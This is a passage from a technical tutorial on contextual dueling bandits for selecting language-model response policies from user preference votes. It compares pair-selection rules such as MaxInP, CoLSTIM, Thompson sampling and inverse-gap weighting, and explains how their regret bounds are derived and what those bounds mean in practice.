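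This makes the formula very cautious. In the running example, the weight vector has length 1.23 and the longest feature vector has length 1.41. The general bound on a utility difference is $2LS$, or about 3.5, which gives $\kappa\approx0.029$. With those values and $\delta=5\%$, confirming that novices prefer B to A takes about 820,000 votes under the formula, compared with 740 under the Hoeffding calculation. An operator who knew that no difference exceeds 1, and restricted the estimates accordingly, could use $\kappa\approx0.197$ and would need about 14,000 votes. The remaining gap is partly due to the bound covering every pair and every round at once.

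### What comparisons leave unknown

If the selector pairs a response policy with itself, the feature difference is zero and each vote has probability one half, whatever the utilities are. The round therefore leaves the estimate and the design matrix unchanged. Random sampling may produce two different texts, but under the Bradley-Terry model for response policies, the user's choice between them still carries no information about the weights. When one response policy is best, showing it twice is the only choice without regret, so the selector must incur some regret to learn more about the weights.

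Comparisons also leave the overall level of utility unknown. If novices only compare A with B, the penalty selects the smallest weights that fit the votes, and the two estimates approach −0.1 and 0.1 instead of the true 0.6 and 0.8. Comparisons with C would place A and B correctly relative to C, but C's absolute utility would still be unknown. Deb and colleagues show that this ambiguity can defeat a safety test that relies on the absolute utility of what users saw.

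Approval ratings on single answers don't have this limitation. If a user sees one answer and gives it a thumb up or down, the selector can fit

$$P(\text{approve}\mid x,a)=\sigma\big(w^\top\phi(x,a)\big),$$

where $w$ is a separate set of weights. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, point out that the two kinds of feedback have the same mathematical form, with a feature difference taking the place of a feature vector. The same regression therefore works for both. But because there is no subtraction, user features no longer cancel. The selector can learn that experts approve 60% of what they see and novices 80%, or that the fallback satisfies seven novices in ten. Even showing the same response policy every time adds information about that policy. The estimated probability still mixes the quality of the answer with the strictness of the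 user.

The standard way to choose a single answer is an *upper-confidence-bound rule*. Saha and Gopalan trace the feedback model behind it to work by Filippi and colleagues in 2010. The selector takes the estimated weights $\hat w_t$ and the design matrix $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\phi(x_s,a_s)\phi(x_s,a_s)^\top$, and shows

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\Big[\hat w_t^\top\phi(x_t,a)+\beta_t\,\|\phi(x_t,a)\|_{V_t^{-1}}\Big].$$

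Suppose novices have rated A 399 times and B only 24 times. With one indicator feature for each response policy and $\lambda=1$, the widths are 0.05 and 0.2. If the estimates are 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, and the radius is 1, the scores are 0.85 and 0.90, so the selector shows B. Further ratings shrink B's width, and the selector keeps showing B only if its estimate rises enough. The rule's weakness is that it gives the largest bonus to the response policy the selector has tried least, which is also the one whose harm rate the operator knows least about.

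### Choosing pairs by their uncertainty

With dueling feedback, the selector has to choose two response policies together. To see how the rules differ, suppose novices have cast 30 votes on each of the three pairs, and the estimates equal the true utilities: 0.6 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. With $\lambda=1$, each pair has a width of about 0.15, so a radius of 3 gives each estimated difference an error bar of about 0.44.

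Saha and Gopalan proposed *MaxInP*, short for Maximum-Informative-Pair. After an initial phase of random pairs, it needs only the estimate, the design matrix and a radius.

1. Fit the weights to all votes so far.
2. For each response policy, check whether some other one beats it by more than the error bar. Drop it if so.
3. Among those that remain, show the pair with the greatest width.

In the example, C trails A by 0.6 and B by 0.8, so MaxInP drops C. A trails B by only 0.2, which is within the error bar, so MaxInP keeps comparing A with B until there are enough votes to tell which is better.

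As long as the confidence ellipsoid contains the true parameters, the best response policy survives step 2, and any other survivor is worse than it by at most twice the radius times the greatest width. Step 3 shows the widest pair because this reduces the quantity that limits the regret. However, MaxInP doesn't take the survivors' estimated utilities into account when choosing among them. It picks the pair with the most unusual features, even if one of the policies barely avoided elimination. MaxPairUCB, a variant from Di and colleagues in 2023, skips the elimination and picks the pair that maximizes the sum of the two estimated utilities plus a multiple of the width.

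*CoLSTIM*, from Bengs and colleagues, chooses the two positions by different rules. It starts from another way of describing a Bradley-Terry vote: the user adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the utility of each answer, then picks the higher total. CoLSTIM imitates this process to choose a leader,

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\Big[\hat\theta_t^\top\phi(x_t,a)+\epsilon_a\,\|\phi(x_t,a)\|_{V_t^{-1}}\Big],$$

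where $\epsilon_a$ is a noise draw, cut off at a fixed limit. In some rounds each response policy gets its own draw, and in others all of them share one, with sharing becoming more common over time. The challenger is the response policy with the best optimistic chance against the leader:

$$b_t=\arg\max_b\Big[\hat\theta_t^\top\big(\phi(x_t,b)-\phi(x_t,a_t)\big)+c\,w_t(a_t,b)\Big].$$

Suppose the noise is 1.5 for A and −0.3 for B. A then scores 0.82 and B scores 0.76, so A leads. With $c=3$, B has an optimistic advantage of 0.64 over A, while C is still 0.16 behind A after adding its error bar, so B is the challenger. If B had led, A would have been the challenger. When no other response policy has a positive optimistic advantage over the leader, the leader is compared with itself and there is no exploration in that round.

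So MaxInP and CoLSTIM both choose A with B, the comparison that caused the most harm to novices in the running example.

The noise matters less than it seems to. Bengs and colleagues note that their regret bound still holds when the cutoff is arbitrarily small, which makes the leader the response policy with the highest estimate. All exploration then comes from the optimistic choice of challenger. A weakness of the rule is that it needs a long initial phase of random selection to get a usable estimate, and it has no meaningful leader during that phase.

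In simulations with 50 arms and ten features, CoLSTIM had lower regret than MaxInP in every setting, and MaxInP did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. But Bengs and colleagues gave both algorithms the same untuned radius, $\sqrt{d\log T}$ for a run of $T$ rounds. A radius that is too large probably hurts MaxInP more, because MaxInP then eliminates almost no arms, while CoLSTIM still chooses a leader with a fairly high estimate. CoLSTIM was also more than 20 times faster at choosing pairs, but this hardly matters with three or six response policies.

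### Choosing pairs at random

*Thompson sampling* explores without an explicit error bar. The selector draws one set of weights at random from its posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set is given the votes, and acts as if the draw were correct. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use two independent draws, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. Each draw selects the response policy that would be best under its weights, and the user compares the two. For draw $j$, the distribution is

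$$p^j(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)\exp\left(-\eta\sum_{s<t}\ell_s(\theta)+\rho\sum_{s<t}\max_a\theta^\top\big[\phi(x_s,a)-\phi(x_s,c_s^j)\big]\right).$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior and $c_s^j$ is the response policy that the other draw chose in round $s$. The sum with $\eta$ measures the fit to the votes. The sum with $\rho$ is the "feel-good" bonus, which favors weights under which some response policy would have clearly beaten $c_s^j$. The bonus is there because ordinary Thompson sampling is known to explore too little in the worst case. Subtracting the features of $c_s^j$ expresses the bonus in utility differences, which are all the votes can measure.

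In the example with 30 votes on each pair, draws from a normal approximation to the posterior, without the bonus, select B about three-quarters of the time and A nearly all the rest. The selector shows B twice in about 56% of rounds and A with B in about 38%. A fills about a quarter of the positions, compared with half under MaxInP or CoLSTIM, so novices see fewer of its answers. But the selector also gets a useful vote in far fewer rounds.

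Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with MaxInP, MaxPairUCB and CoLSTIM on synthetic data with 32 arms and 2,500 rounds. It had clearly lower regret with 5, 10 and 15 features, even though each competitor used the best of four tuning values. It also did well with $\rho=0$, so the bonus may matter more for the proof than for selection, at least on easy synthetic problems. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama used this algorithm in the routing experiments described in the previous section.

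*Inverse-gap weighting* separates estimating from choosing even further. It works with any *regression oracle*, meaning a learner that predicts votes in sequence and whose total prediction error stays close to that of the best function in its class. The oracle can be a logistic regression or something more flexible, and it doesn't have to report its uncertainty. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, use the oracle's estimated utilities $\hat u$ as follows. If $\hat a$ is the response policy with the highest estimate among $K$, every other one gets the probability

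$$p(a)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,[\hat u(x,\hat a)-\hat u(x,a)]},$$

and $\hat a$ gets the rest. The selector then makes two independent draws.

Suppose an expert asks a question and the oracle's estimates are 0.9 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for C. With $\gamma=10$,

$$p(B)=\frac{1}{3+10\times0.6}\approx0.11,\qquad p(C)=\frac{1}{3+10\times0.9}\approx0.08,\qquad p(A)\approx0.81.$$

The two draws give these pairs:

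| Pair | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| A with A | 65% |
| A with B | 18% |
| A with C | 13% |
| B with C | 2% |
| B with B, or C with C | 2% |

If the estimates are right, a response policy with a gap $g$ adds $g/(K+\gamma g)$ to the expected loss of each draw, which is less than $1/\gamma$ however large the gap is. If an estimate is wrong, the response policy is still drawn often enough to reveal the oracle's prediction errors on it, and the oracle's guarantee limits how long such errors can continue. Deb and colleagues combine the two cases in one inequality, which bounds the expected loss of a draw by $2K/\gamma$ plus $\gamma/4$ times the expected squared error of the estimated difference. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the loss from exploration but increases the loss from estimation errors, so $\gamma$ usually starts small and increases as the oracle improves.

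The main drawback is that the probabilities depend only on the estimated gaps, not on how many comparisons support them. The selector explores a response policy that is clearly behind after a thousand comparisons as often as one that is behind by the same estimated margin after three. Independent draws also produce many uninformative pairs, which make up two thirds of all pairs in the example.

AURORA, the full algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, reduces this waste. It keeps every utility function consistent with the votes and lists the response policies that would be best under at least one of them. If only one policy is left, AURORA shows it in both positions and collects no vote. Otherwise it first picks pairs uniformly from the list, and switches to inverse-gap weighting once its estimate of accumulated regret crosses a threshold. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations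 to future work.

### Non-linear utilities

A linear model captures only the interactions that the operator builds into its features, but a neural network can learn others from the data. For example, it can learn that novices like step-by-step answers to long questions but not to short ones.

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, train a network $h(x,a)$ on the same logistic loss, with $h(x,a)-h(x,b)$ in place of the linear utility difference. The first response policy is simply the one with the highest output. In the upper-confidence-bound version, the second one maximizes

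$$h(x_t,b)+\nu\,\sigma_t(b,a_t),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is a width like the one above and $\nu$ is a constant that plays the part of the radius. In the sampling version, the selector draws a random utility difference between each response policy and the first, with a spread of $\nu\,\sigma_t$, and takes the highest. To compute the width, Verma and colleagues use the gradient of the network's output with respect to its initial weights as the feature vector. This treats a very wide network as if it were nearly linear in its weights. They prove an error bound for the estimated differences, again because votes reveal nothing else, and extend the theory to binary feedback on single answers.

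The approximation takes a lot of memory and computation. A network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 12,100 weights, so its design matrix has about 146 million entries. The guarantee requires the network's width to grow with the number of rounds and with $1/\kappa$. The experiments use only synthetic problems. With a handful of response policies and a good text embedding, an operator may do as well by hand-picking a few interaction terms for a linear model.

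### Two poor answers at once

Showing a weak answer next to a good one is tolerable because the user can take the good one, but showing two weak answers leaves the user without a good one. In the first rounds, some rules for choosing pairs produce two weak answers much more often than others.

MaxInP is prone to this because almost every response policy survives elimination at the start. The widest pair is then the two policies whose features differ most, regardless of quality. Inverse-gap weighting has the same problem because both draws are nearly uniform while $\gamma$ or the estimated gaps are small. In AURORA's opening phase, the draws are exactly uniform over its list. Thompson sampling makes its two draws from a posterior that is still close to the prior, so both can be bad.

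CoLSTIM carries the same risk during its initial rounds, when it chooses pairs at random. After that, the leader is usually a response policy with a high estimate, and exploration comes from the choice of challenger. The neural rules also fill one position with the response policy that has the highest current estimate, but this doesn't reduce the risk in the first round, when the untrained network outputs zero for every response policy.

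Deb and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic items. They scored each item by its chance of beating the best available item, and compared the score of the better item in each displayed pair with that of a trusted baseline item. A cumulative ratio below 1 means that even the better items were worse than the baseline overall.

| Rule | Items | Items better than the baseline | Lowest average ratio | Required ratio | Rounds below it |
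|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | 50 | 14% | 0.839 | 0.95 | about the first 100 |
| Inverse-gap weighting | 40 | 10% | 0.862 | 0.98 | about the first 190 |

The bad period is short relative to the 10,000 rounds in each run, but every user in it gets worse service. Much of the problem comes from the size of the catalog. With 40 items, of which four beat the baseline, two uniform draws are both worse than the baseline 77% of the time. With three response policies, both draws pick the worst one in only one round out of nine. An operator with a short list of decent policies therefore faces less risk than the synthetic tests suggest, although a single harmful policy would change that. The safe versions of these rules, covered in a later section, keep the baseline in one of the two positions when there is little evidence.

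### Where practice departs from theory

The algorithms in these experiments differ from the ones in the proofs. Deb and colleagues multiplied the theoretical radius by 0.02 for MaxInP, and Li and colleagues picked the best of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for each competitor. Bengs and colleagues used 500 random pairs in CoLSTIM's opening phase, whereas the formula requires nearly three million with ten features, a weight vector of length 1 and a planned run of 10,000 rounds, even under the most favorable contexts.

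Shrinking the radius is sensible because the formula is so cautious, but the proof then no longer applies. The operator also has to choose the new value. The researchers could compare settings by their regret, but an operator cannot observe regret with live users, and so has to tune on simulated users or old logs and hope that the setting carries over.

Posterior sampling has a similar gap. The posterior from logistic votes can't be sampled directly, so Li and colleagues use *Langevin dynamics*, which repeatedly moves the weights downhill on the loss and adds random noise. The result approaches a true posterior sample only if the steps are small and there are enough of them. Their step size starts at 0.005 and decays at a rate of 0.99 after each round. If that means multiplying it by 0.99, the step size is below 1% of its starting value after 500 rounds and practically zero by the end, when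 new draws would hardly differ from old ones. In that case, the good results may come partly from a selector that had stopped exploring. For language models, Liu and colleagues call their own exact Thompson sampling algorithm intractable and build an approximation instead.

Every informative comparison also needs two answers, whichever rule picks the pair, so the 740 comparisons of A with B require 1,480 answers. When the selector picks the same response policy twice, the system can generate one answer and skip the vote. AURORA saves more by testing whether a vote could still change the choice. According to Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT also asks for comparisons selectively and tries to keep both answers good, which limits the burden on users but gives the selector fewer votes to learn from.

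## What the regret guarantees say

Most of these rules for choosing pairs come with a theorem that bounds the selector's regret. The bound is typically of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. How useful it is to an operator depends on how the theorem defines regret and how large the ignored factors are.

### Five ways to count regret

Let $g_t(a)=u(x_t,a_t^*)-u(x_t,a)$ be the gap between response policy $a$ and the best one in round $t$. The last two columns of the table below give the regret from one round with a novice in the running example, where B is best.

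| Version | Regret in one round | B with C | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\tfrac12[g_t(a_t)+g_t(b_t)]$ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sum, or strong | $g_t(a_t)+g_t(b_t)$ | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Better of the pair, or weak | $\min\{g_t(a_t),\,g_t(b_t)\}$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Top choice only | $g_t(\hat a_t)$, where $\hat a_t$ has the highest estimate | 0 if B ranks first | 0 if B ranks first |
| Best response | $\max_c \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 P(c\succ a_t)+\tfrac12 P(c\succ b_t)\big]-\tfrac12$ | 0.09 | 0.12 |

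Best-response regret uses win rates instead of utilities. It takes the response policy $c$ that would win most often against the pairs the selector tends to show, and measures how far its win rate exceeds one half. The win rate is averaged over the selector's random choice of pair.

A selector that always showed novices B with C would have no weak regret, but its average regret would reach 4,000 after 10,000 rounds. Slow growth in weak regret therefore does not imply slow growth in average regret. Slow growth in average regret does imply slow growth in weak regret, because the better answer's gap is never larger than the average gap. Weak regret suits an application where users take the better answer and lose nothing by seeing the other, but it is a poor fit when the other answer can harm them.

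Measuring regret in win rates instead of utilities often matters less. Saha and Gopalan show that if the weights and features have length at most 1, regret in win rates is between $1/(4e)$ (about 9%) and one half of the average regret in utilities. The two measures differ more when the gaps in utility are larger, because win rates level off. A response policy whose utility is 3 below the best policy's loses 95% of the votes between them, and one that is 6 below loses 99.8%, so win rates hardly distinguish the two.

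### Deriving the standard bound

The derivation is shortest for MaxInP, which drops response policies that are clearly beaten and shows the pair with the greatest width among the rest. Saha and Gopalan start with a phase of random pairs, but the version here instead sets the penalty $\lambda$ to $4L^2$ so that no width exceeds 1.

1. **Confidence set.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated utility difference is within $\beta_t\,w_t(a,b)$ of the true one, in every round. Ignoring logarithms, the radius $\beta_t$ is of order $\sqrt d/\kappa$.

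2. **Width of the chosen pair.** When step 1 holds, $a_t^*$ survives elimination. The estimate for the displayed policy $a_t$ trails that of $a_t^*$ by at most one error bar, and the true gap can be larger by one more. Since MaxInP shows the widest surviving pair,

$$g_t(a_t)\le 2\beta_t\,w_t(a_t^*,a_t)\le 2\beta_t\,w_t(a_t,b_t).$$

The same holds for $b_t$, and therefore for the average of the two gaps.

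3. **Elliptical-potential sum.** Each vote multiplies the determinant of the design matrix by $1+w_t^2$, where $w_t$ is the width of the displayed pair. The determinant starts at $\lambda^d$ and cannot exceed $(\lambda+4L^2T/d)^d$ after $T$ votes, so

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+w_t^2)\le\Big(1+\frac Td\Big)^d.$$

Taking logarithms, and using $w^2\le2\log(1+w^2)$ for widths up to 1, gives $\sum_t w_t^2\le 2d\log(1+T/d)$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on the widths themselves:

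$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\le\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)}.$$

The selector can't keep finding wide pairs, because every vote on one narrows all the pairs that resemble it. Multiplying the sum by twice the final radius gives

$$R_T\le 2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)},$$

which is of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$. One factor of $\sqrt d$ comes from the radius, which has to cover errors in every direction of feature space. The other comes from the widths, because there are $d$ directions to test. The bound on average regret per round falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

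### Lower bounds and short catalogues

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Saha and Gopalan prove that for any algorithm and any $T\ge d^2$, some sequence of feature vectors forces regret of at least a constant times $\sqrt{dT}$.

The proof converts a problem with numerical ratings into one with votes. Suppose each rating is the utility plus Gumbel noise, as in CoLSTIM's model of a vote. If someone collects ratings for two answers and tells a dueling algorithm only which was higher, the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A dueling algorithm with much less regret could then do better on the rating problem than a known lower bound allows.

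This leaves a gap of $\sqrt d$ below MaxInP's rate. Sta'D, a second algorithm in the same paper, closes the gap when the number $K$ of arms is fixed. It sorts votes into stages so that the outcomes within a stage are independent given the pairs. The radius then has to cover only the $K$ arms on offer, and regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}/\kappa$. For seven features and six response policies, this replaces the factor $d = 7$ with $\sqrt{d\log K}$, which is about 3.5.

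Sta'D needs an opening phase of random pairs whose length grows as $d^2/\kappa^4$. With $d=7$ and $\kappa=0.105$, the formula gives more than ten million pairs. The better rate therefore applies only to extremely long runs, and an operator expecting 10,000 requests can't use it.

If the number of arms grows exponentially with $d$, then $\log K$ is proportional to $d$ and the two rates match. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Di, Jin and colleagues, 2023) cites a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ from Bengs and colleagues for that case. MaxInP's dependence on $d$ and $T$ is therefore the best possible when the number of arms is very large, but not when there are only three or six response policies.

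### Consistent votes and flexible models

The standard bound treats every vote as equally noisy. Di and colleagues replace the number of rounds with the total variance of the votes, where a vote that goes one way with probability $p_t$ has variance $\sigma_t^2=p_t(1-p_t)$. The bound for their algorithm, VACDB, is of order

$$\frac d\kappa\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_t^2}+d\Big(\frac{M^2}{\kappa^2}+\frac1\kappa\Big),$$

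where $M$ is the largest slope of the curve, or 0.25 for the logistic. VACDB gives more weight to some votes than to others and estimates the variance from its own prediction errors, so the operator doesn't have to know it. It also needs no opening phase of random pairs, and the contexts can arrive in any order.

The gain is limited under the Bradley-Terry model, where the variance of a vote equals the slope of the logistic curve at that utility difference. Votes are consistent only when one answer is much better, but a selector that is learning well increasingly compares answers of similar utility. Votes on these pairs have variance near the maximum of 0.25, which reduces the first term only by half. Di and colleagues point out that with perfectly consistent votes the regret would be of order $d$, however long the run. Under Bradley-Terry, however, votes become perfectly consistent only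 at infinite utility differences, where $\kappa$ would be zero and the bound meaningless.

Inverse-gap weighting extends the guarantees beyond linear utilities. Suppose the regression oracle's predicted win probabilities have a total squared error of at most $r_T$. Converting them into utility differences multiplies each error by at most $1/\kappa$, so summing the inequality from Deb and colleagues over $T$ rounds limits the total loss to

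$$\frac{2KT}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,r_T}{4\kappa^2},$$

and the best $\gamma$ makes this $\sqrt{2KT\,r_T}/\kappa$. The difficulty is that few flexible models have a proven limit on $r_T$ when the data arrive in an arbitrary order.

All the bounds in the table are for average regret.

| Rule | Main assumptions | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | linear utility; random contexts whose features vary in every direction | $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ |
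| Feel-Good Thompson sampling | linear utility; a prior without abrupt jumps | $d\sqrt T$ in expectation, for a fixed utility range |
| Sta'D | as for MaxInP, with $K$ arms and a long opening phase | $\sqrt{dT\log K}/\kappa$ |
| VACDB | linear utility; contexts in any order | $(d/\kappa)\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}$ plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$ |
| Inverse-gap weighting | an oracle with total squared error at most $r_T$; $K$ arms | $\sqrt{KT\,r_T}/\kappa$ |

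Li and colleagues also extend their analysis of Feel-Good Thompson sampling to non-linear rewards, including the case of a finite list of candidate models.

### What the bound means for 10,000 requests

With seven features, as in the tutoring study, and 10,000 rounds, the standard bound is $700/\kappa$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A selector that showed the worst response policy twice in every round would incur the maximum possible regret, which is 10,000 times the largest utility difference.

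| Largest utility difference | $\kappa$ | $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ | Worst possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 3,600 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 6,700 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 39,600 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 105,000 | 50,000 |

With differences up to 2, the bound rules out the worst two thirds of the range of possible regret, but with differences up to 5 it rules out nothing, because even the worst selector's regret is below the bound. A difference of 5 means that users prefer the better answer 99.3% of the time, which is plausible when the other answer is in the wrong language.

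Restoring the constants loosens the bound further. For differences up to 2 and 95% confidence, the full formula from the derivation gives about 111,000, more than five times the worst possible regret. It drops below the worst case only after about 640,000 rounds. A theorem of this kind also gives no useful guarantee for an individual user's session. For a student who asks 24 questions, even the simplified bound is about 330, while the worst possible regret is 48.

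The lower bound, also without its constant, is $\sqrt{7\times10{,}000}\approx265$. The bounds therefore leave a 25-fold range for the best achievable worst-case regret when differences go up to 2. The upper bounds also assume that every vote follows the preference model and that the selector can show any response policy. Corrupted votes and limits on harm both add to the regret, as later sections explain.

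The rates remain useful for comparing designs. Doubling the number of features roughly cancels the benefit of quadrupling the number of rounds. The rates also imply that a selector built on these rules eventually stops making large mistakes, provided the model is right.

### Weakening the dependence on kappa

Simulations suggest that $1/\kappa$ greatly overstates how much regret large utility differences cause. Di and colleagues multiplied the true weights by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in a problem with five features and 32 arms. VACDB's regret over 4,000 rounds fell as the weights grew, although $\kappa$ shrinks by orders of magnitude over that range. Larger differences make the votes more consistent, so the selector quickly stops showing the weak arms. The proofs treat every round as if it used the most lopsided comparison, even though a good selector rarely makes such comparisons.

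*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that some algorithms can waste comparisons. One of them, VPO, adds a bonus for arms whose advantage over a fixed reference is uncertain, then draws both arms to compare from the resulting distribution. In the paper's example, one arm has a reward of 1, two others have a reward of 0, and the reference puts most of its weight on the good arm. If VPO's first comparison doesn't include the good arm, the bonus favors the two bad arms because it is still uncertain how much worse they are than the reference. VPO then compares the bad arms with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

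This goes wrong with probability at least 16%, and the time to recover grows exponentially with the ratio of the algorithm's allowed reward range to its regularization strength. When that ratio is 10, VPO loses at least 0.5 per round for about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing against a fixed reference doesn't solve the problem, because if the reference is poor, both good arms beat it nearly every time and the votes don't show which is better.

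Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current distribution with one from the previous round's distribution. The standard of comparison then improves as the algorithm learns. If only reward matters, with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and $D$, regret is of order

$$\big(K^{3/2}D^{3/2}+K^2D\big)\sqrt T.$$

For three arms, differences up to 5 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 10,300, well below the worst case of 50,000. With differences up to 10, it rises to 25,400, while the standard bound is multiplied by $1/\kappa$, which is then about 22,000. But Li and Yan prove the result only for a problem without context. An operator with two clearly labeled user types could run a separate copy of the algorithm for each, but the result doesn't apply when the context is a text embedding.

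### Logarithmic and constant regret

Some recent papers on training language models from preferences report regret that grows far more slowly than $\sqrt T$, because they define regret differently.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of $T$, for an objective that combines reward with a penalty for departing from a reference distribution $p_0$:

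$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[u(x,a)]-\frac1\eta D(p,p_0).$$

The penalty $D$ can be any of a family of measures of how far two distributions differ. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for which the best distribution is

$$p^*(a\mid x)\propto p_0(a)\,e^{\eta u(x,a)}.$$

A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. Regret here is the shortfall in $J$ compared with $p^*$, a benchmark that is itself random.

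The rate is faster because, with the penalty, a small error in the estimated utilities shifts the selector's probabilities only slightly, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Without the penalty, the same error can make the selector switch to the wrong arm, so the loss can be as large as the error. The squared widths in step 3 add up to only about $2d\log T$, so the proof doesn't need the Cauchy-Schwarz step that introduced $\sqrt T$. Wu and colleagues assume that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that a finite list of candidate reward functions contains the true one.

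For novices in the running example, with $\eta=1$ and a uniform reference, the benchmark $p^*$ shows A 36% of the time, B 44% and C 20%. It loses 0.23 per answer compared with always showing B, and this loss doesn't count as regret. Its harm rate is 0.92%, nearly twice the limit. A larger $\eta$ brings the benchmark closer to always showing B, but it also raises the regret bound proportionally. With the Kullback-Leibler penalty and a uniform reference, the benchmark's loss per answer is at most $\log K/\eta$. Making this limit of order $1/\sqrt T$ requires $\eta$ of order $\sqrt T$, which brings the regret bound back to roughly $\sqrt T$. The logarithmic rate is therefore an advantage for an operator who wants to stay near a reference distribution, but not for one who wants the best response policy.

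Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, goes further and proves that total regret can stay below a constant however long the algorithm runs. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it adds no bonus for uncertainty. It draws answers from the distribution above, with estimated rewards in place of the true ones, then collects a vote and refits the estimates. Kang measures regret only on the answer with the highest estimated reward and calls this *temperature-zero regret*.

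Two conditions make this possible. First, the set of possible reward functions must be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of them can approximate all the rest. Second, the best answer's reward must exceed every other answer's by at least a fixed margin in essentially every context. The top choice can then be wrong only if the estimates are off by more than some fixed amount. Because the softened distribution keeps showing every answer, votes on all of them continue to arrive, and the chance of such an error falls exponentially. The total expected number of mistakes is therefore finite.

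If rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\eta=1$ and each vote compares two answers, the formula gives a total of more than 270 million times the largest reward gap, even if every reward function with the wrong top choice predicts votes worse than the true one by 0.1 in logarithmic loss. In Kang's simulation, by contrast, with six arms and five-dimensional features, regret per round was almost zero before round 100 of 200. But the evaluation used only contexts in which the best arm led by at least 0.27. When the context is a text embedding, the best answers to some questions will be nearly tied, so the gap condition fails.

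In each round, the simulation drew one of the two answers uniformly at random from all six arms. Under a definition that counted both displayed answers, regret would therefore grow linearly forever. Kang's criterion suits a selector that learns from paid annotators, but not one that learns from its own users.

### When feedback is limited

AURORA, described in the previous section, reduces the number of votes by requesting one only when that vote could still change its choice. Sekhari and colleagues prove that it needs at most about $D_E^2/\Delta^2$ votes however long it runs. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the best response policy beats any other in any context, and $D_E$ measures how complex the class of utility functions is. As with Hoeffding's inequality, halving the margin quadruples the bound. AURORA can therefore keep requesting votes for most of the run if two response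 policies are nearly tied for some users or questions.

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the operator to a fixed number $m$ of feedback rounds out of $T$. The arms are $K$ language models, and the feedback consists of numerical ratings from a person or a judge model rather than comparisons. After roughly every $T/m$ requests, the algorithm collects feedback on whichever prompt so far would most increase the determinant of the design matrix.

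This choice keeps the elliptical-potential argument intact. No prompt since the last purchase could have increased the determinant by more than the one selected, so a single increase covers the widths of about $T/m$ rounds. The sum of squared widths becomes $T/m$ times larger, and regret is of order

$$d\sqrt T\times\sqrt{\frac Tm}=\frac{dT}{\sqrt m}.$$

Rating one round in ten instead of every round multiplies the bound by about 3.2. This bound requires ratings of all $K$ models on the selected prompt. If the operator can rate only the model that answered, the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt K$. Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $T\sqrt{d/m}$ when all models are rated, so the dependence on the budget is optimal in that case. Their bounds have no $1/\kappa$ factor because they assume that average ratings are linear in the features.

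The experiment tested the method on Nectar, a dataset of prompts with GPT-4's judgments of answers from many models, using six models, 40 features and 60,000 rounds. The comparison method requested feedback on whichever prompt was current.

| Feedback rounds | All six models rated: look back | All six rated: current prompt | One model rated: look back | One rated: current prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
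| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 129 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Looking back reduced regret by 25% at the largest budget when only one model was rated, but made no clear difference when all six were. Rating all six models was much more effective. It led to a regret of 673 after 1,000 rounds (6,000 ratings), compared with 1,839 after 10,000 ratings of single models, though the operator has to generate five extra answers each round. The theoretical rate for 1,000 rounds with all six models rated is about 76,000, more than a hundred times the measured regret.

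Ratings collected later usually can't come from the user who asked the question, because that user has left. A paid reviewer or a judge model can assess whether an answer was correct, but can only guess whether the user wanted a proof or a cheat sheet. Later ratings are therefore more useful for routing questions to the policy most likely to answer correctly than for learning what each user prefers.

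### Preferences that no utility can express

All the utility-based bounds fail if preferences form a cycle, which can happen even when every user is consistent. Suppose a third of students rank the personas in the order prover, Socratic guide, cheat-sheet; another third rank them guide, cheat-sheet, prover; and the rest rank them cheat-sheet, prover, guide. Two thirds of students then prefer the prover to the guide, two thirds prefer the guide to the cheat-sheet, and two thirds prefer the cheat-sheet to the prover. If all pairs are equally common, a pooled Bradley-Terry model gives the three personas equal utility and predicts an even split on every pair. Collecting more votes reduces the model's uncertainty about these predictions without correcting them.

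Without utilities, "best" must be defined another way. In a less symmetrical cycle with invented numbers, the prover beats the guide with 60% of the votes, the guide beats the cheat-sheet with 80%, and the cheat-sheet beats the prover with 70%.

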